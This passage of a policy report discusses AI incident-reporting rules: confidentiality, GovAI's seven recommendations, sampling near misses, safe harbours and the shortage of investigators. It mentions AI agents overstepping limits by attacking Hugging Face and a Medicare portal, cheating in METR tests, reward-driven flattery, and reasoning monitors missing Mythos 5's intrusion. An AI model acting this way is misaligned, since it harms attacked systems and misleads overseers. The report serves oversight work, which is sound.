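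| What follows | Shared lessons | Audits, orders or penalties |

The conflict between encouraging reports and enforcing rules is sharpest over who receives the reports. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law protected their reports from legal discovery. But a regulator that promised never to act on what it learned couldn't deal with a company that kept making the same mistake.

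Complete anonymity makes it harder to learn from incidents, because investigators can't ask an unknown reporter follow-up questions. The compromise used in aviation is better for finding root causes, because NASA keeps the reporter's name long enough to ask questions and then removes it.

Accountability can itself improve safety. Wei and Heim cite research that found 10.1 per cent fewer identity theft complaints, on average, in US states that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. The threat of enforcement may have led companies to take fewer risks. Replacing every mandatory report with a confidential one would therefore be a mistake.

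CSET proposes combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from other people and groups, and an accessible channel for the public and journalists. It found that in healthcare, voluntary reporting alone had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. But too many separate systems can lead to duplication, as in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which repeat others. CSET recommends that the federal government set minimum contents for a report, which other bodies could then adapt.

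### Seven proposals for better reporting

In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for the reporting rules in US states and the European Union. The table lists each recommendation with a case or practice that supports it and the main difficulty in carrying it out.

| GovAI's recommendation | Case or practice that supports it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make reports of near misses mandatory | OpenAI's agents misused a shared server two months before they attacked Hugging Face | Many more reports |
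| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | An agent broke into the Medicare portal during an internal test | Secrecy about unreleased models |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | The outside inquiry at OpenAI didn't cover training | Too few investigators |
| Make it easier to tell which agent did something | OpenAI connected its tests with the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended | An agent using stolen credentials can look like their owner |
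| Specify what data developers must keep | A developer may delete logs within weeks | Storage costs and users' privacy |
| Pilot safe harbours, which limit penalties for early and candid reports | Lawyers discourage written accounts of data breaches | Protection for negligent companies |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a recall | Trade secrets and misuse of details |

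Covering near misses would add the most to the cost. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm. If the same were true of AI, a rule covering near misses would produce more than five times as many reports as one limited to harm. The multiple could be much larger, since METR found over 100 cases of cheating in its own tests alone. A rule would have to specify which of these counted.

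A regulator wouldn't have to investigate all of them. It could examine every severe incident and a random sample of the rest. With 100 randomly chosen reports, the margin of error for the share due to any one cause would be at most about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 10 percentage points

A sample of a hundred investigated near misses would be large enough to distinguish a cause behind 70 per cent of near misses from one behind 30 per cent, assuming that investigators always find the cause. The sample would still miss incidents that nobody reported. Even so, it would be a better guide to interventions than thousands of reports without causes.

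Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to sharing lessons than to investigating. Investigators can see confidential training records without publishing them, and other developers seldom need every detail. For example, developers could learn from the GPT-4o update that a reward based on users' ratings may increase flattery, without knowing the exact weight OpenAI gave that reward. But someone has to decide how much detail to share. Under Anthropic's October terms, METR can complain publicly about a redaction but can't overrule it. A law could give the final decision to a board or a court.

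Because people could misuse published details of an incident, the rules for publishing them should depend on the type of fault. A weakness in a server is fairly safe to publish once someone has repaired it, but Wei and Heim point out that failures in a model's behaviour are probabilistic and harder to repair. A prompt that reliably made a model attack real systems might stay dangerous for as long as anyone used that model. Investigators could share such a prompt privately with other developers and publish only the kind of failure it revealed. Anthropic evidently considers some detail safe enough to publish now, since it released the transcript of Mythos 5's intrusion so that others could build on its analysis.

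Safe harbours need narrow terms. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole. A safe harbour for AI could protect companies that report incidents promptly and completely, as the FAA protects pilots who report theirs, but leave the companies liable for the harm and for anything they concealed.

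The shortage of investigators may be the hardest problem to solve with a law. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell works for a security vendor and offered no study, but the amount of material supports him. If six people spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged, and each worked 1,800 hours a year, they would need

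9,200,000 / (60 × 6 × 1,800) ≈ 14 years

Investigators will therefore have to let models do most of the reading, but models make mistakes that affect the search for causes. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated. People would need to check a sample of what the models dismissed as well as what they flagged. A public board could train investigators for this work and send them to whichever company had the incident, so each developer wouldn't need a full team of its own.
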